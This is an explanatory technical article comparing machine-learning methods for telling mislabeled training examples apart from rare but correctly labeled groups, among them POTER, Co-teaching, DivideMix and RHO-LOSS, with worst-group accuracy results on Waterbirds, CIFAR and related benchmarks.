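Jo and colleagues randomly flipped training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and compared the worst-group accuracy of several methods. The table includes nearest-neighbor label correction and their own method, POTER, both explained below. END, from 2022, emphasizes examples a model is uncertain about rather than those it gets wrong. The results for END and JTT come from the paper that introduced END.

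| Method | Waterbirds, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% flipped | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 15.1% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| Nearest-neighbor correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
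| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

JTT's performance drops the most, as expected, because it copies mislabeled examples along with the hard ones. END's performance barely changes because it selects examples the model is uncertain about, and a model can confidently disagree with a wrong label. However, END is about 8 points worse than POTER when the labels are clean.

Group DRO doesn't select individual errors, but wrong labels can still make it upweight the wrong examples. If the developer forms groups from the recorded labels, a landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird is placed with the waterbirds on land, the group that most needs help. Flipping 30% of the Waterbirds training labels adds about 1,049 landbirds to that group and leaves only about 39 of its 56 real waterbirds, so about 96% of the group is landbirds. Even at 10% noise, the share is 87%.

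CivilComments is an exception. With 30% of labels flipped, automatic feature reweighting fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%, about level with POTER at 63.1%, while group DRO fell from 69.0% to 50.1%. Jo and colleagues suggest that tuning on clean validation data led automatic feature reweighting to use nearly equal weights within each class. That leaves only class balancing, which already works well on this data set.

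### Weights from a clean reference set

POTER ignores the loss and asks how closely each training example resembles a small set of clean validation examples. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between points:

1. The developer picks a reference set from the validation data. In the experiments with random noise, it had equal numbers of images with the usual and the unusual attribute in each class, such as waterbirds on water and on land.
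2. A pretrained network that has never trained on the task turns every image into a list of features.
3. Within each class, an algorithm finds the cheapest way to move the training images' probability onto the reference images, where the cost is the squared distance between features. This also gives a number $f_i$ for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would change if that image had more probability.
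4. Each image gets a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The weights are then rescaled so that each class has the same total.
5. A network trains once with ERM, sampling images according to their weights.

A sparrow mislabeled as a waterbird is compared with the reference waterbirds. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets a low weight no matter how high its loss is.

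Transport weights depend on how many training images lie near each reference image, as well as on distance. Suppose that 90 training images lie close to one reference image and 10 lie equally close to another, and that each reference image must receive half of the probability. A rule based only on the nearest distance would give all 100 images the same weight. With those equal weights, transport would have to move some of the probability from the 90 to the more distant reference image. Giving each of the 90 a lower weight reduces the total transport distance. When Jo and colleagues replaced transport with distances to the nearest reference images on clean Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

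### Correcting labels with nearest neighbors

Another approach fixes the labels before looking for errors. Stromberg and colleagues replace each example's label with the majority label among its $k$ nearest neighbors in a trained network's feature space. They then apply an existing method that uses the model's errors to retrain the last layer.

The vote works well if an example's neighbors share its true class and the errors are independent. With 30% of labels wrong, a majority of five neighbors is wrong 16% of the time, but a majority of 25 is wrong less than 2% of the time. Noisier labels therefore require more neighbors, and the group of similar examples must be large enough to supply them.

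Stromberg and colleagues tested the correction with two error-based methods. RAD upweights the examples that a heavily regularized linear model misclassifies. SELF fine-tunes the last layer on a class-balanced set of the errors with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
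| RAD with corrected labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| SELF with corrected labels | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |

SELF had the highest accuracy of the four methods with clean labels, but its accuracy collapsed when a tenth of the labels were flipped. It selects the misclassified examples with the highest loss, which are especially likely to be mislabeled.

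RAD with corrected labels reached 86.9% at 30% noise in Stromberg and colleagues' experiments, compared with 68.9% in Jo and colleagues'. The main difference is probably where the noise was. Stromberg and colleagues took features from a network trained on clean labels and added noise only to the data for retraining the last layer. Jo and colleagues added noise to the training data for the whole network. The correction may therefore work less well without clean data for learning the features.

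### Noise concentrated in rare groups

So far, the noise has affected every group at the same rate. Real annotators may make more mistakes on unusual examples, as Koh and colleagues suspected for comments that mention certain identities. Jo and colleagues therefore flipped labels only in the two rare groups of Waterbirds, which together have 240 training images.

| Wrong labels in the rare groups | Wrong labels overall | Nearest-neighbor correction | POTER |
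|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 77.5% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 72.6% | 86.4% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 52.9% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 17.9% | 82.4% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 78.3% |

The collapse is hard to predict from the overall noise rate. Even at the highest noise level, a developer who checked 100 random training images would expect to find only three wrong labels.

Voting can make concentrated noise worse. If 60% of the labels in a cluster are wrong, a majority of 25 neighbors from that cluster is wrong about 85% of the time, so voting removes many correct labels. When a group is small, some neighbors may also come from other groups. POTER is less vulnerable because it compares each image with clean reference images instead of its noisy neighbors. At 60% noise, about 22 waterbirds on land still have the correct label, and POTER gives them a high weight because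 they resemble the reference images.

The pattern on CelebA was similar but milder. When 60% of the blond men were mislabeled, which affected only 0.5% of all training labels, nearest-neighbor correction reached 63.7% and POTER reached 84.8%.

### Weights from influence on a target set

A third approach directly estimates whether giving an example more weight would help the worst group. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu et al., 2025) trains a network with ERM on most of the training data and holds out the rest, for example 10%. It then repeatedly refits the last layer on the held-out examples and adjusts each example's weight according to its effect on a separate target set with clean labels and group labels.

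The effect comes from a formula called an influence function. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on held-out example $i$, $L$ the loss on the target set, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If example $i$'s weight rises by a small amount $\delta$, the refitted parameters shift by about $-\delta H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. The target loss therefore changes by about $\delta$ times

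$$I_i = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i .$$

The algorithm raises an example's weight when $I_i$ is negative, because more weight on that example would lower the target loss, and lowers the weight when $I_i$ is positive. The target loss gives more weight to groups with high losses, using much the same rule as group DRO.

For example, take a model with one parameter, where $H = 0.2$ and the gradient of the target loss is $-0.4$. Suppose the model gives a held-out image of a waterbird a 40% probability of being a waterbird. If the image is labeled correctly, the gradient of its loss is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ and its influence is $-(-0.4)(-0.6)/0.2 = -1.2$, so it gains weight. If it is mislabeled, the gradient is $+0.4$ and the influence is $+0.8$, so it loses weight. If the probability were 1% instead, there would be an even stronger reason to upweight the correctly labeled image. A method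 based only on the loss would treat that image the same as a mislabeled landbird with the same loss.

Computing $H^{-1}$ for a whole network would take a great deal of computation, but it is practical for the last layer. Leaving $H$ out lowered worst-group accuracy on all four standard benchmarks. For example, it fell from 92.9% to 87.5% on Waterbirds and from 78.5% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. With $H$ included, worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5% over the four benchmarks, compared with 82.0% for group DRO.

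When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Almost all mislabeled examples from rare groups got weights close to zero. However, only the held-out data was noisy, so this is an easier test than adding noise to all the training labels, as Jo and colleagues did.

### The need for clean validation data

Each of these methods relies on some clean data to tell useful hard examples from wrong labels, or at least to choose its settings. A small amount can be enough. On Waterbirds with the original training labels, POTER reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy with about 60 reference images and 90.9% with all 599. It also reached 89.3% without any group labels, using the whole validation set as the reference and choosing settings by average accuracy, though the balanced backgrounds in that validation set probably helped.

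The reference labels don't have to be perfect either. When 30% of them were flipped, about 60% of the reference images labeled as waterbirds showed landbirds, yet POTER's worst-group accuracy fell only to 82.5%. The validation labels used to choose settings may also have affected this result, and errors in them can be more misleading than errors in the reference labels.

The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds and 133 waterbirds on land backgrounds. If 10% of its labels were wrong, the images labeled as waterbirds on land would include about 47 landbirds and 120 real waterbirds. A perfect classifier would score only 72% on this group, or about 13% if the validation set had the same proportions as the training set. Choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy could therefore mean choosing a worse model.

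Qiao and colleagues conclude that a developer with a limited annotation budget should spend more of it on the quality of the target set. The target set also has to include every group that matters. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation data entirely.

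## Is it better to train on low-loss examples instead?

Small-loss filtering, the opposite of hard example mining, trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that a high loss means a wrong label. It can work well without clean reference data when many labels are wrong, but it can also remove a rare class from training completely.

### Why do networks fit correct labels first?

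*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared how networks learn real data and random noise, and found that they learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this to the gradients, which point in the same direction for correctly labeled examples of a class, but point in different directions and partly cancel out for mislabeled ones.

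Suppose 100 photos of cats look alike to an untrained network. Eighty are labeled "cat", and the other 20 have labels spread evenly over nine other classes. The network gives each class a probability of 0.1. Summed over the photos, the cross-entropy gradient's upward push on a class's score is the number of photos with that label minus 100 × 0.1, which is +70 for "cat" and about −8 for each other class. The update moves all 100 photos toward "cat", which lowers the loss on the 80 and raises it on the 20. The network can fit the 20 only by using details that set them apart, which takes longer.

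Training on low-loss examples assumes that the correct label is the most common one among similar examples. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) states a stricter version of this assumption, that most labels in each class are correct.

### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters:

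1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the same minibatch.
2. Each network selects the fraction $R$ of the batch with the lowest loss.
3. Each network takes a gradient step on the examples that the other one selected.
4. $R$ falls over the first ten passes through the data, then stays constant.

If $\tau$ is the share of wrong labels, the fraction kept at pass $T$ is

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\left(\frac{T}{10},\, 1\right).$$

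With 45% wrong labels and a batch of 128, each network selects 99 examples at the fifth pass and 70 from the tenth pass on. The discard rate starts low because a new network hasn't memorized anything yet, and it rises before memorization begins.

The second network is meant to limit the damage from selection mistakes. Once a single network has fit a wrong label, that example has a low loss, so the network keeps selecting it. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes.

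The table shows test accuracy averaged over the last ten of 200 passes. "Random" noise spreads each class's wrong labels over all the other classes, and "paired" noise moves them all to one other class.

| Data set | Wrong labels | Plain training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, random | 76.3% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50%, random | 48.9% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45%, paired | 49.5% | 72.6% |
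| CIFAR-100 | 20%, random | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50%, random | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45%, paired | 32.0% | 34.8% |

Paired noise is harder because the correct label has 55% of a class's examples and a single wrong label has the other 45%.

Some of the gain would also be available from stopping early. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, replaced half of CIFAR-10's labels at random and recorded both the best and the final accuracy. Plain training peaked at 79.4% and ended at 57.9%, while Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching, peaked at 85.7% and ended at 84.1%. Its lead was 26 points at the end of training but only 6 points at the peak. (Picking the peak requires test data, so a real developer would do a little worse with either method.)

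The method also needs an estimate of the noise rate. Han and colleagues varied the final discard rate on handwritten digits with 45% paired noise. Discarding 56% of each batch instead of 45% raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.9%, but discarding 68% lowered it to 69.5%. Losing some correctly labeled images does little harm when each digit has thousands of similar ones.

Gains are smaller when label errors occur naturally. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracies of 69.2% for Co-teaching and 67.2% for plain training on Clothing1M, a set of a million images from shopping websites. On animal photos with about 8% wrong labels, fine-tuning two trained networks with Co-teaching raised accuracy from 79.4% to 82.2%.

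### Splitting the losses in two

DivideMix estimates which labels are wrong without a preset discard rate. It first trains two networks on all the data for a few passes. Before each later pass, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses from one network, where the curve with the lower mean $\mu_1$ represents correct labels. The probability that an example with loss $\ell$ has a correct label is then

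$$w = \frac{\pi_1\, \mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\, \mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\, \mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the two curves and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $\ell$. For example, suppose that 80% of the losses follow a curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, and the other 20% follow one with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5. An example with a loss of 0.7 has a 93% probability of being correct, and one with a loss of 1.0 has only a 2% probability.

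The other network trains on this split. For examples with $w$ of at least 0.5, it blends each label with the network's own prediction according to $w$. For the remaining examples, it replaces each label with the average of the two networks' predictions.

| CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random | Plain training | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.7% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 57.9% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 26.1% | 92.9% |
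| 90% | 16.8% | 75.4% |

The result in the last row is possible because some replacement labels happen to be correct. With 90% of labels replaced, 19% are still correct, compared with 9% for each wrong class, so the correct label remains the most common.

The split works best when the losses form two separate humps. Yue and Jha (2022) note in *CTRL* that with less than about 20% noise, average losses tend to form one hump with a long tail. On clean data, a two-part mixture may still label some correct examples as noise, which Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out about their own filter in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise*.

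### Generalized cross-entropy

A loss function can also reduce the influence of high-loss examples gradually. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced the loss $(1-p_t^{\,q})/q$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Learning from Failure later used this loss for its biased network. The loss approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0, and for positive $q$ its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_t^{\,q}$. The table compares this factor at $q = 0.7$, the setting in most of the paper's experiments, with the corresponding factor for focal loss at $\gamma = 2$.

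| $p_t$ | Generalized cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Cross-entropy gives an example with $p_t = 0.1$ nine times the gradient of one with $p_t = 0.9$. Focal loss raises this ratio to about 380, and generalized cross-entropy lowers it to about 2.

With 40% random label noise, generalized cross-entropy raised accuracy over standard cross-entropy from 81.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100. When 40% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes were changed to a similar class, such as from truck to automobile, it reached only 76.7%, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network became confident in wrong labels when the classes looked alike. A truncated version, which ignores examples with $p_t$ below 0.5 after an initial period, reached 82.3% with the same noise.

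Setting $q = 1$ gives every example the same weight on the gradient of $p_t$. This setting has the strongest theoretical guarantee against noise, but the network reached only 9.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise. Even on clean data, larger values of $q$ slowed training and lowered accuracy.

The loss that protects a network from wrong labels can also keep it from learning rare examples that are labeled correctly. This makes it suitable for training the biased network in Learning from Failure.

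### When does a high loss mean a wrong label?

Small-loss filtering discards the high-loss examples that hard example mining emphasizes. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds appear in only 56 of the images with land backgrounds, or 1.6%. A network that has so far learned only the background gives these images the same high loss as mislabeled landbirds, so filtering would discard them.

Which is better depends on three quantities. Let $r$ be the rare group's share of the data, $h$ the fraction of the group that still has a high loss, and $\eta$ the share of the data with wrong labels. If all the wrong labels have a high loss and no other common examples do, the share of high-loss examples with correct labels is

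$$\frac{rh}{rh+\eta}.$$

| Rare group $r$ | Fraction with high loss $h$ | Wrong labels $\eta$ | Correct labels among high-loss examples | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 89% | Emphasize |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.5% | Discard |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | Neither |

Emphasizing high-loss examples is reasonable if wrong labels are much less common than rare examples that the network hasn't learned. If many labels are wrong and the network learns the rare group almost as quickly as the rest, it is reasonable to discard high-loss examples instead. In the last row, emphasizing them would mostly amplify wrong labels, while discarding them would remove 80% of the rare group. A smaller rare group makes emphasizing riskier. It can also make discarding riskier, because networks often learn small groups late.

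Filtering can also make its mistakes permanent. If the filter discards a rare group early, the network doesn't train on that group, so the group's loss stays high and the filter keeps discarding it. DivideMix keeps the high-loss images, but if both of its networks classify a gull in a forest as a landbird, it may replace the correct label with a wrong one.

### How often do filters discard rare classes?

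Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for handling wrong labels on seven sets of medical images in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They used a trained classifier to add plausible label errors, and measured accuracy at the end of training. One of the sets, DermaMNIST, has about 7,000 training images of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size.

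| Method | 20% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.0% | 55.4% |
| Co-teaching | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| DivideMix | 66.7% | 66.9% |

At 20% noise, Co-teaching kept nearly all correctly labeled images of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labeled image of two minority classes. Its accuracy on those two classes was zero. The correctly labeled images in these classes had higher losses than most of the mislabeled images in the data set. At 50% noise, Co-teaching beat plain training overall but did worse on most of the smaller classes.

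Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of class imbalance, using tissue images with 20% noise. When the classes were nearly balanced, Co-teaching beat plain training in every class. They then removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy, 87.6% against 82.5%, but did worse than plain training on the minority classes.

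An experiment on CIFAR-10 shows why a single loss threshold fails. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) used 50% label noise and made the largest class ten times the size of the smallest. Images wrongly labeled as the largest class tended to have lower losses than correctly labeled images of the smallest class. Within each class, however, wrongly labeled images had higher losses than correctly labeled ones, so the paper fits a separate mixture model to the losses in each class. *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) also recommends separate thresholds.

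Using a separate loss threshold for each class protects rare classes, but not rare groups within a class. Only 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training data are on land, so discarding the 6% of waterbirds with the highest loss could remove all those on land. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering a data set might remove a minority group in this way.

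Wei and colleagues filter examples by the distance between each example's features and its class average, instead of by loss. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, a correctly labeled image was closer to its class average than a mislabeled one 95% of the time in classes with over 100 images, but only 83% of the time in classes with under 20. At 50% noise, these figures fell to 92% and 74%. Small classes are harder to filter even by distance, perhaps because a few wrong labels can shift the average.

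Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that Co-teaching may discard rare but informative examples with a high loss. They study telescope surveys, which look for transients, such as supernovae, by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one. Most of the resulting detections are artifacts. The researchers trained a classifier on simulated transients and real survey detections, labeling all the survey detections as artifacts although some were real transients. To avoid losing the rare transients, they propose a version of Co-teaching with a separate discard rate for each class.

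The table shows the share of supernova-like detections that each method found after they mislabeled some of the simulated transients as artifacts.

| Transients among the "artifacts" | Plain training | Co-teaching | Separate discard rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 79.8% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 79.2% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| 35% | 76.4% | 80.7% | 81.2% |

Ordinary Co-teaching found more supernovae than plain training at every noise level, and more than the new version at 15% noise. These results don't support the warning, but they are a weak test of it because the two training classes were about the same size, so transients weren't rare during training, and because the table doesn't show how many transients the filter discarded.

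### Do training dynamics separate rare from wrong?

An example's history during training contains more information than a single loss. In 2020, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced dataset cartography, which records the probability the model gives to an example's label after each pass through the training data. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability.

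Suppose that over five passes, a gull on land gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and a sparrow mislabeled as a waterbird gets 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The gull has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.32, so it is "ambiguous". The sparrow has a confidence of 0.1 and a variability of 0.05, so it is "hard to learn". Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples were often mislabeled, and that ambiguous ones helped most with generalization to other data sets. But the network may never learn some correctly labeled gulls, which would then be classed as hard to learn, and it may eventually memorize some mislabeled sparrows, which would be classed as ambiguous.

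Yue and Jha's CTRL method clusters training examples by their whole loss curves and treats the examples in the highest-loss clusters as mislabeled. It clusters each class separately because the curves differ by class. Like setting a separate loss threshold for each class, this doesn't protect a rare group within a class.

Another signal is the area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is the network's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label, averaged over training. A mislabeled example tends to have a negative average, because similar examples raise the score of its true class. A rare example that resembles a larger class can also have a negative average. Wei and colleagues object that this method, like Co-teaching and DivideMix, assumes balanced classes.

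In 2018, Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events, in which a network goes from classifying a training example correctly to misclassifying it. They found that many examples are never forgotten, and that removing a large share of these barely affects accuracy. The most frequently forgotten examples include both unusual and mislabeled ones, so the count alone isn't enough to decide which to keep.

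Maini and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with second-split forgetting:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it fits the examples.
3. Continue training on the second half only.
4. Record how soon the network starts to misclassify each example from the first half.

They found that networks forget mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones comparatively slowly, whereas the two are hard to tell apart using signals from the first half alone. The network soon forgets a mislabeled sparrow because the second half has many similar sparrows with the correct label. For an unusual bird, the second half may have no similar examples with a different label. Waterbirds on land could be a harder case, since the second half would contain about 1,750 landbirds on similar backgrounds, which might make the network forget the waterbirds quickly too.

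### Do rare examples have to be memorized?

Feldman argued in 2019 that a network may need to memorize some examples to reach the best possible accuracy. If the data consist of many small subpopulations, such as unusual species or camera angles, some may appear only once in a training set of $n$ examples. The training data don't show whether such an example represents about $1/n$ of future inputs or is an outlier that will never recur. Fitting an outlier barely reduces accuracy if it changes predictions only for nearly identical inputs, while failing to fit a useful example means getting its subpopulation wrong.

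For example, suppose that 1,000 subpopulations each make up one in 10,000 inputs. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 368 of these subpopulations will appear exactly once. A model that doesn't fit those 368 examples, and so gets their subpopulations wrong, has an extra test error of 368/10,000, or 3.7 percentage points. More generally, Feldman proves that the expected extra error is at least the expected number of such examples that the model doesn't fit, times the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears once.

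Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this by removing memorized examples from the training data. They counted an example as memorized if networks were much more likely to classify it correctly when trained on it. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, even though some memorized examples were mislabeled or atypical.

This seems to conflict with the results for group DRO, which worked better when regularization kept the network from fitting every example. The results differ because the 56 waterbirds on land share a pattern with the other waterbirds, and the network can memorize each image instead of learning that pattern. Feldman's single examples have no such pattern in the training data, so the network can learn from them only by memorizing them.

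Methods that resist wrong labels by limiting memorization may therefore help small groups less. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested noise-resistant training on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 in which the minority group made up 30% of the data. The majority group's calibration stayed stable until about 25% of labels were wrong, but the minority group's was sensitive to even low error rates.

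## Can a holdout model tell useful hard examples from noise?

Hard example mining can fill training with mislabeled examples, and small-loss filtering can discard rare groups, because both methods rely on the network's current loss, which can be high for either kind of example. A second model trained on separate data can help tell them apart. If it can predict an example's given label, the label is probably correct and the network can probably learn it.

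Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, turned this idea into a selection rule called RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection). They designed it to speed up training on web data, which is often too plentiful to use in full, and not to protect rare groups.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a network has trained on data $D$, and let $H$ be a held-out set with inputs $x_H$ and labels $y_H$. The best next example $(x, y)$ is the one that would most raise the probability of the held-out labels if the network trained on it. Testing every candidate this way would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives the same probability in another form:

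$$p(y_H \mid x_H, x, y, D) = \frac{p(y \mid x, H, D)\; p(y_H \mid x_H, D)}{p(y \mid x, D)}$$

This step assumes that an input without its label gives no information about other labels. The factor $p(y_H \mid x_H, D)$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. Taking logarithms of the other two factors gives a difference between two cross-entropy losses:

$$\text{score} = L(y \mid x;\, D) - L(y \mid x;\, D, H)$$

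The first term is the network's current loss on the example, and the second is the loss it would have after also training on the held-out data. If training on the held-out data would lower the loss from 2.0 to 0.4, it would make the example's label about five times as probable. By Bayes' rule, training on the example would then make the held-out labels about five times as probable too.

Calculating this score exactly is still impractical, so Mindermann and colleagues make three approximations:

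1. Ordinary gradient descent replaces Bayesian updating. A single network takes one step on each batch.
2. The second loss comes from a holdout model trained only on $H$. This model stays fixed, so it needs to compute its loss on each training example only once.
3. The holdout model can be much smaller than the main network.

At each step, the network computes its loss on 320 random examples, subtracts the stored holdout losses, and trains on the 32 examples with the largest differences. Choosing all 32 at once assumes that training on one hardly changes how useful the others are.

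To test the approximations, the researchers compared the rankings they produced with those from a version that used much more compute, retraining five networks after every batch. On handwritten digits with 10% wrong labels, the rank correlation was 0.76 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third, so the practical rule follows the theory only loosely.

Keeping the holdout model fixed may help. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the main network reached 88.6% accuracy with a fixed holdout model and 86.1% with one that also trained on the selected data. The updated model became less accurate over time, and its scores led the main network to train on more mislabeled images.

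### Four examples

The table applies the rule to four images that might appear in Waterbirds, with invented losses.

| Image | Current loss | Holdout model's loss | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Sparrow mislabeled as a waterbird | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Duck among reeds, not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Gull in a forest, from a group missing from the holdout data | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

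Selecting by current loss would pick the mislabeled sparrow first and the gull in the forest second. RHO-LOSS picks the duck, which the holdout model classifies correctly and the main network doesn't yet. It skips the gull as well as the sparrow because the holdout model can't predict either label.

Better approximations wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in the objective. If the held-out data contain no waterbirds on land, learning to recognize them does little to lower the held-out loss. The same can happen when a group is present but small. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain only five or six waterbirds on land, and a small model trained on it would probably rely on the background.

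### Does the rule speed up training?

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on seven data sets, including Clothing-1M, the set of images from shopping websites. The table compares RHO-LOSS with training in random order and with selecting the examples with the highest loss. CINIC-10 is a larger set of small images similar to CIFAR-10, and CoLA consists of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

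| Data set | Target accuracy | Passes, random order | Passes, RHO-LOSS | Final, random order | Final, highest loss | Final, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 69% | 30 | 2 | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | Not reached | 65 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85% | Not reached | 49 | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | 77 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 47.5% | 116 | 65 | 50% | 4% | 60% |
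| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | 97 | 38 | 80% | 36% | 83% |
| CoLA | 80% | Not reached | 39 | 76% | 78% | 80% |

Averaged over five network architectures, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps on Clothing-1M than training in random order. All 40 of these runs used the same small holdout model, which was only 62% accurate. A weak holdout model can be enough because even a strong one couldn't predict a random wrong label.

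The researchers also tracked how many mislabeled examples each method selected when 10% of the labels were wrong. Selecting by loss or by gradient size picked far more of them than random sampling did, while RHO-LOSS avoided them. In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the work, the highest-loss examples were overwhelmingly mislabeled. At that 10% rate, a draw of 320 examples contains 32 wrong labels on average, enough to fill the training batch. This helps explain how selecting by loss could end at 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

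Avoiding noise isn't enough. When Mindermann and colleagues selected the examples with the lowest holdout loss and ignored the current loss, accuracy on Clothing-1M reached only 48%. That rule has no way to skip examples the network has already learned.

Some of the accuracy gains in the table come from extra data. On CIFAR and CoLA, every method trained on half of the training set, but RHO-LOSS also used the other half to train its holdout model. In another experiment, the researchers split the training set in two and trained a holdout model on each half to score the other, so that both methods could use all the data. The gain in final accuracy then shrank from 7 points to 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and from 4 points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. RHO-LOSS still needed fewer passes. For example, it reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 87 passes instead of 142.

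*Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) reports that RHO-LOSS reached reasonably good accuracy within a few passes, but then improved little and ended with lower accuracy than other selection methods, possibly because a fixed holdout model becomes less informative once the main network outperforms it.

### How serious is the blind spot?

Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 that kept every image from 20 classes but only 6% of the images from the other 80. Selecting by loss or gradient size took more images from the rare classes than random sampling did, while RHO-LOSS took somewhat fewer. The holdout model had seen few images from these classes, so it had a higher loss on them. The researchers count selecting fewer rare-class images as a strength because those classes matter less for average test accuracy, but it is a weakness for anyone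 concerned with worst-group accuracy.

In *REDUCR*, Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on the worst class directly. On Clothing-1M, their method improved it by around 15% over the best earlier selection method. They also observed that on imbalanced data, selecting by training loss gave more consistent worst-class results than RHO-LOSS but lower average accuracy. The blind spot can therefore substantially reduce worst-class accuracy on Clothing-1M, the data set where RHO-LOSS saved the most steps.

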